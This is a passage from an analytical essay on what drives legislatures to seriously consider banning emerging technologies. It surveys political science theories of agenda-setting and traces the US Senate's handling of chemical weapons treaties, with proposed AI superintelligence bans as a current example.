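# What Moves Legislators to Seriously Consider Banning an Emerging Technology

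## What a ban is and what counts as serious consideration

A ban on a technology is a legal prohibition on developing, making, selling or using it, with no set end date. Legislatures have approved some form of ban on chemical weapons, antipersonnel landmines, CFCs (the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer) and human cloning. Some members of the US Congress now want to ban the most advanced artificial intelligence. Such measures are rare. Legislators hear many warnings about new technologies from scientists, campaigners, companies and their own voters, but most of these warnings lead to neither a hearing nor a bill.

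It is hard to establish why legislators seriously consider a few proposed bans and not the many others, partly because the size of a danger is a poor predictor of when they respond to it. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) complained that political science could not explain how a dormant issue, such as pollution, becomes a major controversy at one particular moment when the grievance behind it is already old. Several possible causes also often arrive together. A disaster brings news coverage, the coverage brings letters, and a company that sees a law coming changes its position. Afterwards, everyone involved has some reason to credit their own part.

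### The forms a ban can take

The simplest form of ban is a statute that makes the activity illegal. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001, for instance, made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. A statute like this binds private and public bodies and stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

A moratorium, or pause, lasts for a set time or until stated conditions hold. Senator Bernie Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from AI's dangers. Such a moratorium can outlast any fixed date, because it ends only if Congress passes that legislation, and a moratorium with a demanding enough condition is hard to tell from a ban. One bill can also contain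 both. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The term roughly means AI that exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks, though the bill's definition also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. This ban has no end date, but the bill would separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

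Congress can also restrict a technology through a funding rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids the use of public funds for a named activity. Since 2015 Congress has used one to keep the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. The rider formally restricts only the agency, but nobody may lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission, so in practice it works as a ban. Congress has to renew it with each spending bill.

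An export ban stops sales abroad but still allows production and use at home. In 1992 Congress banned exports of antipersonnel landmines for one year, while American forces kept their own stocks. Because the ban was temporary, it was also a moratorium.

Finally, a legislature may consent to a treaty the executive has negotiated, as the US Senate did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Legislators can attach conditions to the finished text or refuse it, but they have limited room to rewrite it. They also usually need to pass a separate statute to apply the treaty's rules to companies and individuals at home.

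These differences matter for judging how far legislators have moved. A senator who votes for a one-year export halt has accepted much less than one who votes to outlaw production, even if both votes appear in the record as support for a "ban".

### How a proposal moves through a legislature

Most of the cases depend on a few features of the US Congress, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes. Only members can introduce bills. Nearly every bill then goes to a committee, a standing panel of members who specialise in a subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones it spends time on.

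The committee may spend that time on a hearing, where agencies, industries and interest groups testify, but a bill can advance without one. The markup is the step that counts procedurally. At this meeting, the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

Congressional aides read the mail, meet lobbyists, brief the member they work for, and work with Congress's own lawyers to draft bills. When a subject is new and technical, an aide may be the only person in the office who has looked at it closely, so a warning said to have "reached a senator" has often reached one of the senator's aides instead.

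After a committee approves a bill, party leaders decide whether it reaches the floor, and many approved bills never do. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. They bring up most bills under a fast-track procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires the support of two thirds of those voting, so it suits bills that few members oppose. For a contested bill, they can set specific terms for debate and amendments and pass it with a simple majority.

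Senate leaders have weaker tools because no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill. Opponents can therefore block a final vote by filibuster, that is, by extending debate or threatening to. Supporters then need cloture, a vote to limit debate, which takes three fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators. They often need those 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and again to bring it to a final vote. Until March 1975, cloture took two thirds of the senators voting, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The rule could change again. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, four short of 60, and Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, found the party divided over whether to alter it. For now, a contested technology ban needs votes from both parties unless its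 supporters can fit it into one of the few kinds of measure exempt from the filibuster. It also needs the president's signature, because Congress seldom reaches the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto.

A treaty goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and then to the Senate floor, where two thirds of the senators voting must approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The House doesn't vote on the treaty itself, but it does vote on any bill to implement it.

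Parliamentary systems work differently because the government normally comes from the majority in parliament and controls most of its timetable. In Britain, a bill from an ordinary member rarely becomes law unless ministers support it or at least don't oppose it, and party managers expect members to vote with their party. A minister's agreement to act may therefore be the decision that matters, and it may come before any bill exists. Ratifying a treaty is also easier in Britain because the government needs no two-thirds majority. It lays most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. In the European Union, only the Commission, the executive body, can ordinarily propose a law. The European Parliament can pass a resolution calling for a ban, which is a sign of attention but well short of a bill.

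### Stages of engagement

The stages below run from dismissal to law. Each has a sign that an outsider can check, so we can place a case without relying on what legislators later said about their own sincerity.

| Stage | Observable sign | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No hearing, no bill, no official reply | Silence may reflect ignorance or a deliberate choice |
| Hearing | A committee takes evidence on the technology | The chair may want publicity and no law |
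| Bill | A numbered text, ideally with co-sponsors from both parties | Introduction costs almost nothing |
| Committee action | Members amend the text and vote to send it on | The chamber's leaders may never schedule it |
| Floor vote | A recorded vote with names | Leaders sometimes stage votes they expect to lose |
| Enactment or ratification | A signed law, or a treaty formally joined | The text may be much weaker than the original proposal |

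Real cases skip steps or take them out of order. A bill often precedes any hearing, and a rider can become law without its own hearing. Dismissal is the hardest stage to study because it leaves little evidence. Cobb and Elder, borrowing from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, described the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues, so that a proposal fails without anyone having to vote against it.

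### Why a bill alone is weak evidence

The introduction of a bill seems to be weak evidence that Congress is moving toward action, though news reports tend to treat it as a sign of that. In the Congress of 2021–22, Brookings counted 9,806 bills introduced in the House and 5,428 in the Senate, against 362 public laws, or about 2.4 percent. Committee time is much scarcer than bills. House committees and subcommittees held 1,714 meetings of all kinds in those two years, down from 7,896 in 1977–78. That is roughly one meeting for every six House bills introduced in 2021–22.

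Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, found much the same for 2023–24. The average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members. On one day in March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, and none went further.

So a common textbook test looks too loose. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* takes the idea of an institutional agenda, the items up for "active and serious consideration", from Cobb and Elder's later work, and counts any bill sent to a committee as part of that agenda. Since almost every bill goes to a committee, that test would class Biggs's 521 as seriously considered. An announcement is even weaker evidence of serious consideration. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their superintelligence ban on 23 September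 2026, weeks after first announcing it, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that it did not yet have the number a bill receives on introduction.

Most resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a regulation that an agency has just issued, never get a vote in either chamber. In *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024*, Hay and Perez (2025) counted 461 resolutions introduced, of which 70 got a vote in at least one chamber and 61 passed at least one. Both chambers approved 37, of which 20 became law and presidents vetoed 17. These resolutions can avoid the filibuster, so passage rates after the first vote are probably higher than they would be for a technology ban. But the pattern fits the Congressional Research Service's description of committees, where the people who control the schedule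 mostly hold votes they expect to win. Getting a vote is therefore some evidence that a proposal is expected to pass.

Counting laws has the opposite fault, because it misses bills enacted as part of other bills. Volden and Wiseman cite Representative Don Bacon, who sponsored 59 bills in 2023–24. None became law under its own title, but substantial parts of 11 were enacted in larger measures such as the annual defence bill. Washington Monthly made a similar point about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, which included several proposals that the raw statistics count as dead in committee. It also observed that nobody has a useful count of serious attempts at law, since bills written for a press release are not labelled as such. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 pages in 2021–22, according to Brookings, so there is now far more room to include one bill in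 another. Checking whether a ban failed therefore means searching the larger bills too.

Co-sponsors from both parties are better evidence of serious consideration than a bill's introduction. Fifteen bills by Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, became law in 2023–24, and apart from those that named post offices, every one had a Republican co-sponsor. This may partly reflect selection, since uncontroversial bills attract co-sponsors easily. Still, given the 60-vote rule, a ban with sponsors from only one party has no apparent way to pass the Senate. On this reading, serious consideration starts when people who control scarce legislative time use it on a specific ban, as when a chair holds a hearing on it, a committee marks it up, or leaders give it a vote. A general hearing on a technology's risks falls short of that.

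### Five candidate influences

Constituent pressure is what a legislator's own voters tell the legislator they want. It includes constituent contact (letters, emails, calls and visits from people in the district) and the legislator's guess about how those people will vote next time.

Protest is collective public action, such as a march, strike or occupation, meant to attract the attention of people who are not taking part. Protesters may live anywhere, and a legislator may learn of them only from the news.

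Industry testimony is what companies with a stake in the technology tell legislators, in a hearing or privately. These companies do not necessarily oppose a ban, because a company that already sells a substitute, meaning another product that does the same job at a tolerable cost, may benefit from one.

Scientific consensus means broad agreement among researchers who know the subject, in a form legislators can cite, such as an assessment by a national academy. A warning from one eminent scientist is not consensus, though legislators may treat it that way.

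A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time, such as an industrial accident or the 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Unlike the other four, a focusing event is something campaigners can rarely produce, although they can have a proposal ready when one occurs. Theories of how issues reach the agenda address why that readiness might matter.

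### What would show that an influence mattered

Timing is the easiest thing to check. Protest that began after a committee had approved a bill cannot explain the approval. Industry testimony is the clearest example of this problem. Chairs invite witnesses after deciding to hold a hearing, so a company's testimony cannot be the reason the hearing took place. The testimony may well affect what happens next, and a private conversation months earlier may have affected the decision to hold the hearing. Timing can also be misleading, because legislators sometimes act before pressure arrives in order to head it off.

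The influence must also have reached the people who acted. Letters in an office's files, a record of meetings, or a staff member's recollection can show this. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a senator who cites a scientific report may have changed position because of it or may have wanted a respectable reason for a position they already held.

The hardest requirement is showing that engagement did not rise without the influence. This takes a comparison, which could be with another legislature that faced the same technology without the protest, with the same legislature before the accident, or between members who heard from constituents and members who did not. A field experiment creates the comparison by randomly choosing which real legislators or offices receive some form of contact. A natural experiment relies on chance events, such as rain that keeps people away from a march in one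 town but not in the next. National bans offer neither kind of experiment. Each is a single decision in a single country, and several of the five influences are usually at work and affecting one another. For example, an accident may be what led constituents to write to their legislators.

Even a good comparison can mislead when different causes can produce the same result. Suppose one legislature bans a chemical after an accident, and a neighbouring one bans it without an accident because its scientists were unusually persuasive. The accident was not necessary for a ban, but it may still have been what moved the first legislature. The causes that matter can also differ by stage. Many letters might be enough to get a hearing, which takes only one willing committee chair, but have no effect on the sixtieth senator whose vote a bill needs.

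## What theories of lawmaking predict

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of why legislatures act when they do. Hardly any deal specifically with technology bans, but each describes a mechanism, and we can ask what it implies for a ban. The explanations also apply to different stages of lawmaking. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) separates getting an idea onto the agenda from getting officials to adopt it.

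### How a problem gets attention

The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Scholars now call it the multiple streams framework, after three kinds of activity that Kingdon thought ran largely independently. In the problem stream, journalists, officials and campaigners argue over which conditions the government should address. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and sometimes before there is a problem for them to solve. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and the balance of power in the legislature. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for the people who do use them to get a measure passed.

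On this account, a ban depends heavily on what someone drafted beforehand. A workable ban has to define the technology, list exemptions and set penalties, and attention usually fades before anyone can write one from scratch. An alarming event should therefore produce hearings and speeches but no law if no text is ready, and a well-drafted ban may sit unused for years. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, which seems to suit new technologies. But the framework is easy to apply after the fact. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, so a fair test needs evidence that the draft existed before the window opened.

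Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) tries to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. They argue that Congress has limited attention, so it leaves most subjects to a few committees, agencies and companies that specialise in them, an arrangement they call a policy monopoly. The monopoly lasts as long as most people share a favourable picture of the subject, such as nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity, and critics have nowhere else to take their complaints. If critics change that picture, or convince another committee that the subject belongs to it, new hearings bring news coverage, which draws in more committees.

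New technologies often arrive in what Baumgartner and Jones call a wave of enthusiasm, which leaves behind agencies and committees with an interest in promoting them. A ban would then need a later wave of criticism. We should expect a long period in which proposals fail, followed by several measures in quick succession, with hearings in committees that had not handled the technology before. The theory predicts this pattern better than its timing. It is also less useful for a technology so new that no policy monopoly, meaning a stable group of institutions that controls policy on it, has formed.

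Thomas Birkland studied the focusing events that may set off such a change. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, reserves the term for events that are rare and harmful. Dolly the sheep is therefore a borderline case, since her birth hurt nobody but alarmed people about what might follow. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of them changed which issues dominated the field, and they could also lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups then tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it, so an event's effect depended partly on who was already organised.

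Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska did highly visible damage, and in Birkland's account public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident had less tangible effects, in a field that was already polarised, and it had less influence on policy. The comparison suggests that an accident will do more to advance a ban when people can see the damage and the parties have not yet taken sides, but it can't establish this because the two accidents differed in many other ways.

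### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. Below are his names for the categories, with hypothetical bans as examples.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: fishing fleets want to ban a pesticide that its makers defend | Entrepreneurial politics: a ban costs a few firms a great deal and makes everyone slightly safer |
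| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics: the maker of a substitute wants to ban a cheaper rival product | Majoritarian politics: a ban removes a product most households use, for everyone's safety |

Many technology bans belong in the entrepreneurial cell. Suppose five companies each earn $80 million a year from a technology, and banning it would lower every person's annual risk of death by one in five million. In a country of 340 million people, the ban would save 68 lives a year. At $10 million per life, that benefit is worth $680 million a year, while the companies would lose $400 million, so the ban looks worthwhile.

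The benefit, however, is $2 per person. Someone whose letter raised the chance of a ban by one in 100,000 would gain, on average, two thousandths of a cent. A company whose lobbying cut the chance of a ban by five percentage points would save an average of $4 million a year. Five companies can also agree on a plan far more easily than 340 million people can. A senator will therefore probably hear from all five companies but from almost none of the people the ban would protect.

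The companies also have an advantage because they need to block a bill only once. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter that builds on Wilson's table, points out that a proposal must get through every choke-point between a committee and the president's signature. If a bill had a 70 percent chance of passing each of six independent stages, its overall chance would be about 12 percent. The chapter concludes that proposals with organised opponents and no organised supporters usually fail.

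An entrepreneur can change this by doing the organising that nobody else has enough reason to do. The chapter's example is Representative Henry Waxman, who helped people with rare diseases organise before Congress passed a law supporting drugs for them. An entrepreneur for our ban might recruit victims' families, or companies that sell a substitute. The ban would then have organised groups on both sides, which would make it a case of interest group politics and improve its chances.

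A shock makes the ban seem more valuable. If a disaster convinced people that the risk was a hundred times larger, the ban would be worth $200 to each of them. Even then, one letter would be worth only a fifth of a cent to its writer, so the ban's higher value alone does not explain why voters would mobilise. But a shock can also give millions of people the same information without any effort on their part, make them angry, and make legislators worry about the next election. The companies' best response is to call for more study and wait for attention to fade, so a shock may have no lasting effect unless somebody is ready to use it.

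In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper describes a case of this kind. By 2010, public anger over the financial crisis had lost some of its focus. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired an investigations subcommittee, subpoenaed emails from the bank Goldman Sachs and found employees disparaging investments that the bank was selling to clients. Republicans had been filibustering the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. According to Culpepper, they still disliked the bill but gave way within days of Levin's hearing because they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. The case had both a shock and an entrepreneur, so it cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. Congress loosened the law for some smaller banks in 2018, which fits the expectation that companies regain influence once public attention fades.

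Wilson's table is also hard to apply when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which is probably normal in a technology's first years. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, relays a question about this common situation from the legal scholar Peter Schuck. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself shapes who bears the costs, and so sorts policies by which side has organised. Organisation is easier to observe, but this approach is close to circular, because the chapter counts a group as organised partly by its ability to reward and punish politicians.

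### Voters who are not paying attention

Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators respond even to people who do not follow an issue, though on Wilson's logic such people have little influence over it. A voter with no opinion today has a potential preference, the opinion they would form if someone told them what the legislator had done. Before a vote, legislators estimate how likely someone is to tell voters and how many voters that would affect.

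According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of study notes, inattentive voters are more likely to form a preference when an effect is large, comes soon, or is concentrated in one place, or when an instigator draws attention to it. Blame also requires what Arnold calls traceability, which means voters must notice a harm, connect it to something the government did, and find that their own representative contributed to it.

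Most of this suggests that legislators will not act on a preventive ban. They get no credit when a ban works, because the accident it prevented never occurred. The losses come sooner and in particular places, as when a factory closes. A legislator who lets a ban die in committee has usually cast no vote that an opponent could cite after a disaster. Arnold's theory therefore implies that most bans will stall without a recorded vote, and that forcing one can change the outcome if members think a disaster is likely enough.

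It also implies that supporters will try to make the costs of a ban hard to trace. They can put the ban in a large spending bill, as with the rider on genetically altered embryos, so that members never vote on it separately. They can also modify the proposal, for instance by giving companies several years to adapt. But if supporters avoid a separate vote, they lose the pressure that a public vote creates.

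### Experts and lobbyists

Legislators who don't understand a technology have to rely on someone who does. Peter Haas argued in 1992 that governments facing such uncertainty turn to an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. These experts tell officials what is at stake, and some take government posts from which they can press for their preferred policy. Haas wrote mainly about cooperation between governments, including the agreement on CFCs, so applying the theory to a legislature extends it beyond his main subject.

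If Haas is right, experts will agree on the cause of a harm before a ban passes, and countries where those experts have better access to government will act earlier. But agreement about a hazard is not enough to produce a ban, because experts can accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about prohibition. DeLong quotes Wilson's remark that agency choices reflect what executives "learned in college a decade or two earlier", which suggests that some expert influence is slow and arrives only when students become officials.

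Lobbyists supply expertise too, but Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that they usually change legislators' minds. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to persuade or to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study of farm bills which implied that farm groups were buying votes for an extra $180 each in 1985 and $130 in 1990, prices they found implausibly low. They propose instead that lobbyists give allied legislators research, drafts of amendments and political intelligence to help them do more of what they already wanted to do.

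In their model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue and everything else. Say an office has 100 staff hours a week and puts 10 of them into a ban. If a lobbyist's help frees up 20 hours and the office divides its time in the same proportions, work on the ban rises only to 12 hours. An office that already puts 40 hours into the ban would put in 48, which is why lobbyists favour their strongest allies.

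The lobbyist gains even more by making help depend on the office's own effort. Suppose the lobbyist adds an hour for each hour that staff spend on the ban. If the first office still puts in its own 10 hours, the lobbyist adds 10 and the ban gets 20 hours of work. An unconditional gift of 10 hours would have added only one hour of work on the ban.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a campaign with good research and no money can still get access if some legislator already sympathises. The campaign's help should show up first as more bills, amendments and hearings, and the most useful ally is a committee chair. But the model does not explain why any legislator sympathises in the first place. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion mainly when a member has weak views, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt, as with the last few senators needed for cloture on a ban.

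Constituent pressure in favor of a measure should make its supporters work harder and its opponents fight it less hard, and it may change the votes of members in the middle. A study that looked only at votes would miss much of this effect.

### Where the theories conflict

Theorists disagree about whether events cause change or only help proposals that have already been prepared. According to a reading note on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon saw powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly as reinforcing existing concerns, while Birkland saw focusing events as shifting the balance of power. The Exxon Valdez spill fits both views. Oil spill legislation had been proposed long before the spill, but Congress was deadlocked over it for fourteen years, until the spill happened. Nuclear power gives more reason to doubt that events cause change, since American utilities had almost stopped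 ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Disasters that struck when nobody had drafted a proposal would be the most informative cases. If they led to hearings but no law, Birkland could be right that events draw attention, and Kingdon could be right that enactment depends on a prepared proposal.

The theories also differ on whether experts must agree before legislators act. Haas expects disagreement among experts to delay action because it leaves governments without clear advice. Baumgartner and Jones give reason to expect nearly the opposite at the early stages, because a policy monopoly is most secure when its experts agree in public, and a public quarrel among them gives outsiders a reason to step in. In Wilson's and Arnold's accounts, legislators can act without scientific agreement if they face organised pressure or fear blame. The cases can help settle this if we can date expert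 agreement separately from the first hearing and the final vote.

| Question | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What does a sudden event do? | Birkland: it mobilises groups and can shift power between them | Kingdon: it leads to a law only if a proposal is ready |
| Must experts agree first? | Haas: yes, and disagreement delays a ban | Baumgartner and Jones: open disagreement can draw in new committees |
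| How does policy change? | Haas: in steps, as shared knowledge grows | Baumgartner and Jones: in a burst after long inaction |
| Can a small benefit to everyone outweigh large losses to a few firms? | Wilson: rarely, without an entrepreneur or a shock | Arnold: yes, if legislators expect voters to trace blame to them |
| What does lobbying mostly change? | Hall and Deardorff: how hard allies work | Persuasion theories: how undecided members vote |

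## How the US Senate moved from refusing to ratifying chemical weapons bans

Poison gas caused about 70,000 American casualties in the First World War, roughly a third of the Army's total, and most Americans loathed gas by the war's end. In 1925 American diplomats helped write the Geneva Protocol, a treaty that forbids the use of gas and germ weapons in war. The Senate set it aside in 1926 and did not consent to it until 1974. In 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also outlaws making and keeping chemical weapons.

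Each treaty needed the same two-thirds vote, so we can compare the Senate's decisions and ask what changed between them. Almost everything changed over seventy years, so two shorter comparisons are more informative. The Senate treated the same ban differently in 1922 and 1926, and the same treaty differently in 1996 and 1997.

### A ban that never got a vote

In March 1922 the Senate voted 72 to 0 to approve a treaty that banned gas warfare in the same words as the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Only one senator, James Wadsworth of New York, spoke against it. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. The Protocol was meant to revive the ban, and President Coolidge sent it to the Senate in January 1926.

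The Chemical Warfare Service, the Army branch that made gas and protected troops against it, had the most to lose from a ban. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) traces its campaign to September 1919, when the Service's head, General Amos Fries, gathered a few former gas officers to organise and pay for publicity. One of them founded an association of the Service's veterans to lobby congressmen, and another worked through contacts in the chemical industry.

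The boldest argument made by opponents of the Protocol was that gas was humane. Army doctors recorded 70,552 American soldiers as gassed, of whom 1,221, or less than 2 percent, died. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that opponents often contrasted figures like these with the 25 percent of soldiers who died when artillery shells hit them. But Faith points out that the Army's count came from hospitals, so it missed men who died on the battlefield. A British report based on interviews with German prisoners suggested that, in some cases, a quarter or more of gas casualties had died. An abridged copy of the report in the Army's files has Fries's name on it.

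The Service also looked for peacetime uses. It had some success with insecticides and none with a paint to repel barnacles, and its doctors treated patients' colds with chlorine. Faith concludes that most of the public remained sceptical. The campaign did much better with organised groups. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the wartime Service, and in August 1925 the Society's annual meeting called the Protocol a menace to humanity and national safety. The American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars also opposed it. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history exhibit, finds the veterans' opposition the most surprising, since many of them had been through gas attacks. The veterans' leaders may not have spoken for their members. One Legion member who supported the Protocol was confident that 90 percent of the men at any Legion post would vote for it.

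The Protocol's supporters had no comparable organisation. The White House didn't ask the War and Navy departments to speak for it, although both leaned in its favour, and senators who wanted military advice turned to Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the Protocol in June 1926. Only five senators spoke when it reached the floor that December, and its supporters withdrew it because they expected to lose. Arnold's theory predicts that most bans will end this way, with an outcome that voters can't trace to individual legislators.

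Memories of the war had faded a little since 1922, but probably not enough to turn a unanimous vote into a likely defeat. Opponents also had far more time, since the Senate acted on the earlier treaty within seven weeks of its signing but waited almost eighteen months to debate the Protocol. NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, suggests that the earlier treaty did better because the 1922 delegation had included a senator. That treaty also came out of a popular conference on naval disarmament. With only two votes to compare, we can't separate these explanations, but the episode does fit Wilson's expectation about small groups with a lot to lose.

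### Dead sheep and a forty-year-old text

In March 1968 an Army jet sprayed the nerve agent VX in a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Some of it drifted into a nearby valley, where about 6,000 sheep died or fell ill. The Army paid the ranchers but avoided accepting responsibility. The incident made news, but Congress did little about chemical weapons for most of the next year.

The change came after NBC broadcast a report on the weapons in February 1969. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic representative from Buffalo, watched it with his wife. By his own account, she asked what he knew about the weapons and he had no answer. He asked the Army for a briefing, found it evasive and began publishing his questions. He then helped expose a plan to carry old gas munitions across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic, which led to House hearings that May. In July, a nerve agent leak on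 Okinawa injured more than twenty Americans and revealed a stockpile that the government had not disclosed.

By then President Nixon had ordered a review of the whole programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from the university. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely, renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, and promised to send the Protocol back to the Senate. That month Congress restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal chemical agents.

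The eleven months between the sheep deaths at Dugway and the broadcast suggest that the incident was not enough on its own, though it looks like a textbook focusing event. A broadcaster had to make it a national story, and Congressman McCarthy, who fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, had to keep asking questions. Kingdon's other condition, a ready proposal, was also met, since a finished text had existed since 1925. Officials had other reasons for the review as well, because they doubted that germ weapons were controllable enough to be useful and worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply. Public embarrassment probably explains why the review happened in 1969 better than it explains the conclusions.

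Nixon sent the Protocol back to the Senate on 19 August 1970 (*Message to the Senate Transmitting the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, 1970). The American Chemical Society reversed its old opposition the following month.

The Protocol stalled again, this time because some of its supporters wanted a broader ban. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the Nixon administration held that the Protocol covered neither. Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* examined both practices in light of the Protocol and recommended that the Senate approve it. The Harvard Crimson's *Geneva Protocol on CBW* describes a nationwide coalition that formed to press the Senate to include both in the ban. After hearings in 1971, the Foreign Relations Committee declined to send the Protocol to the floor under Nixon's interpretation.

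The Ford administration broke the deadlock in December 1974. It kept the narrow legal interpretation of the Protocol but renounced as policy the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around bases, and most first use of tear gas. The Senate consented 90 to 0. By then the concession restricted the military little, because American troops had left Vietnam the year before. Consent to the Protocol also changed fairly little, because the United States reserved the right to answer a chemical attack in kind and kept its stockpile, and President Roosevelt had already promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

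### Paying for new nerve gas

Despite the unanimous vote of 1974, senators took up chemical weapons again in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration asked for money to make binary weapons. A binary shell holds two less dangerous chemicals that combine in flight to form a nerve agent. Supporters said binary weapons would be safer to store than the ageing stockpile and would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. Opponents doubted that the weapons would work and that European allies would let the Army keep them where it expected to need them.

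The House refused to fund new chemical weapons in 1982, 1983 and 1984. The Senate was almost evenly split, and in 1983 Vice President George Bush twice broke ties in favour of the weapons, but negotiators from the two chambers then removed the money. In 1985 the House accepted production on certain conditions, and Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of the older stockpile. Production began in December 1987 and stopped in 1990, when Bush, by then president, was negotiating cuts with Moscow.

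A senator could agree in 1974 never to use gas first and vote in 1983 to manufacture more of it without contradiction, because the Protocol did not ban possession. The votes on binary weapons therefore measure opinion on the harder question that the Chemical Weapons Convention would raise, which was whether to possess chemical weapons at all. In 1983, half the Senate voted to produce more of them.

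### What gas attacks abroad changed

Two attacks on civilians came before the 1997 vote. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed as many as 5,000 people. That September, after further gas attacks on Kurds, the Senate passed sanctions against Iraq a day after they were introduced, though they never became law. One of the sponsors was Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who later led the fight against the Convention.

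Halabja and the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops expected Iraqi gas attacks, probably helped the negotiations more than the Senate vote years later. In 1991 Bush agreed to give up even the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper opposing ratification, criticized this "unilateral concession" and a retreat on inspections for speeding up the talks. More than 130 countries signed the convention in January 1993.

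In the second attack, in March 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing a dozen people and injuring more than 5,000. The Convention had been before the Senate for well over a year, so senators had both a recognised problem and a finished proposal, but still no vote followed. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) faults President Clinton for not using the attack to press for a vote. Supporters later used the attack as an argument for ratification, as in the Los Angeles Times article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* (1996). But in September 1996 the administration had to withdraw the Convention to avoid defeat.

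### From withdrawal to consent in seven months

The Senate approved the same text on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, even though the November 1996 election had added two Republicans to the majority that had been ready to reject it. Krepon, Amy Smithson and John Parachini wrote the fullest account of how this happened. They belonged to the Henry L. Stimson Center, a Washington research group that campaigned for the treaty. Smithson briefed Senate offices and Parachini ran a coalition of more than twenty organisations, so they had reason to see campaigns as effective.

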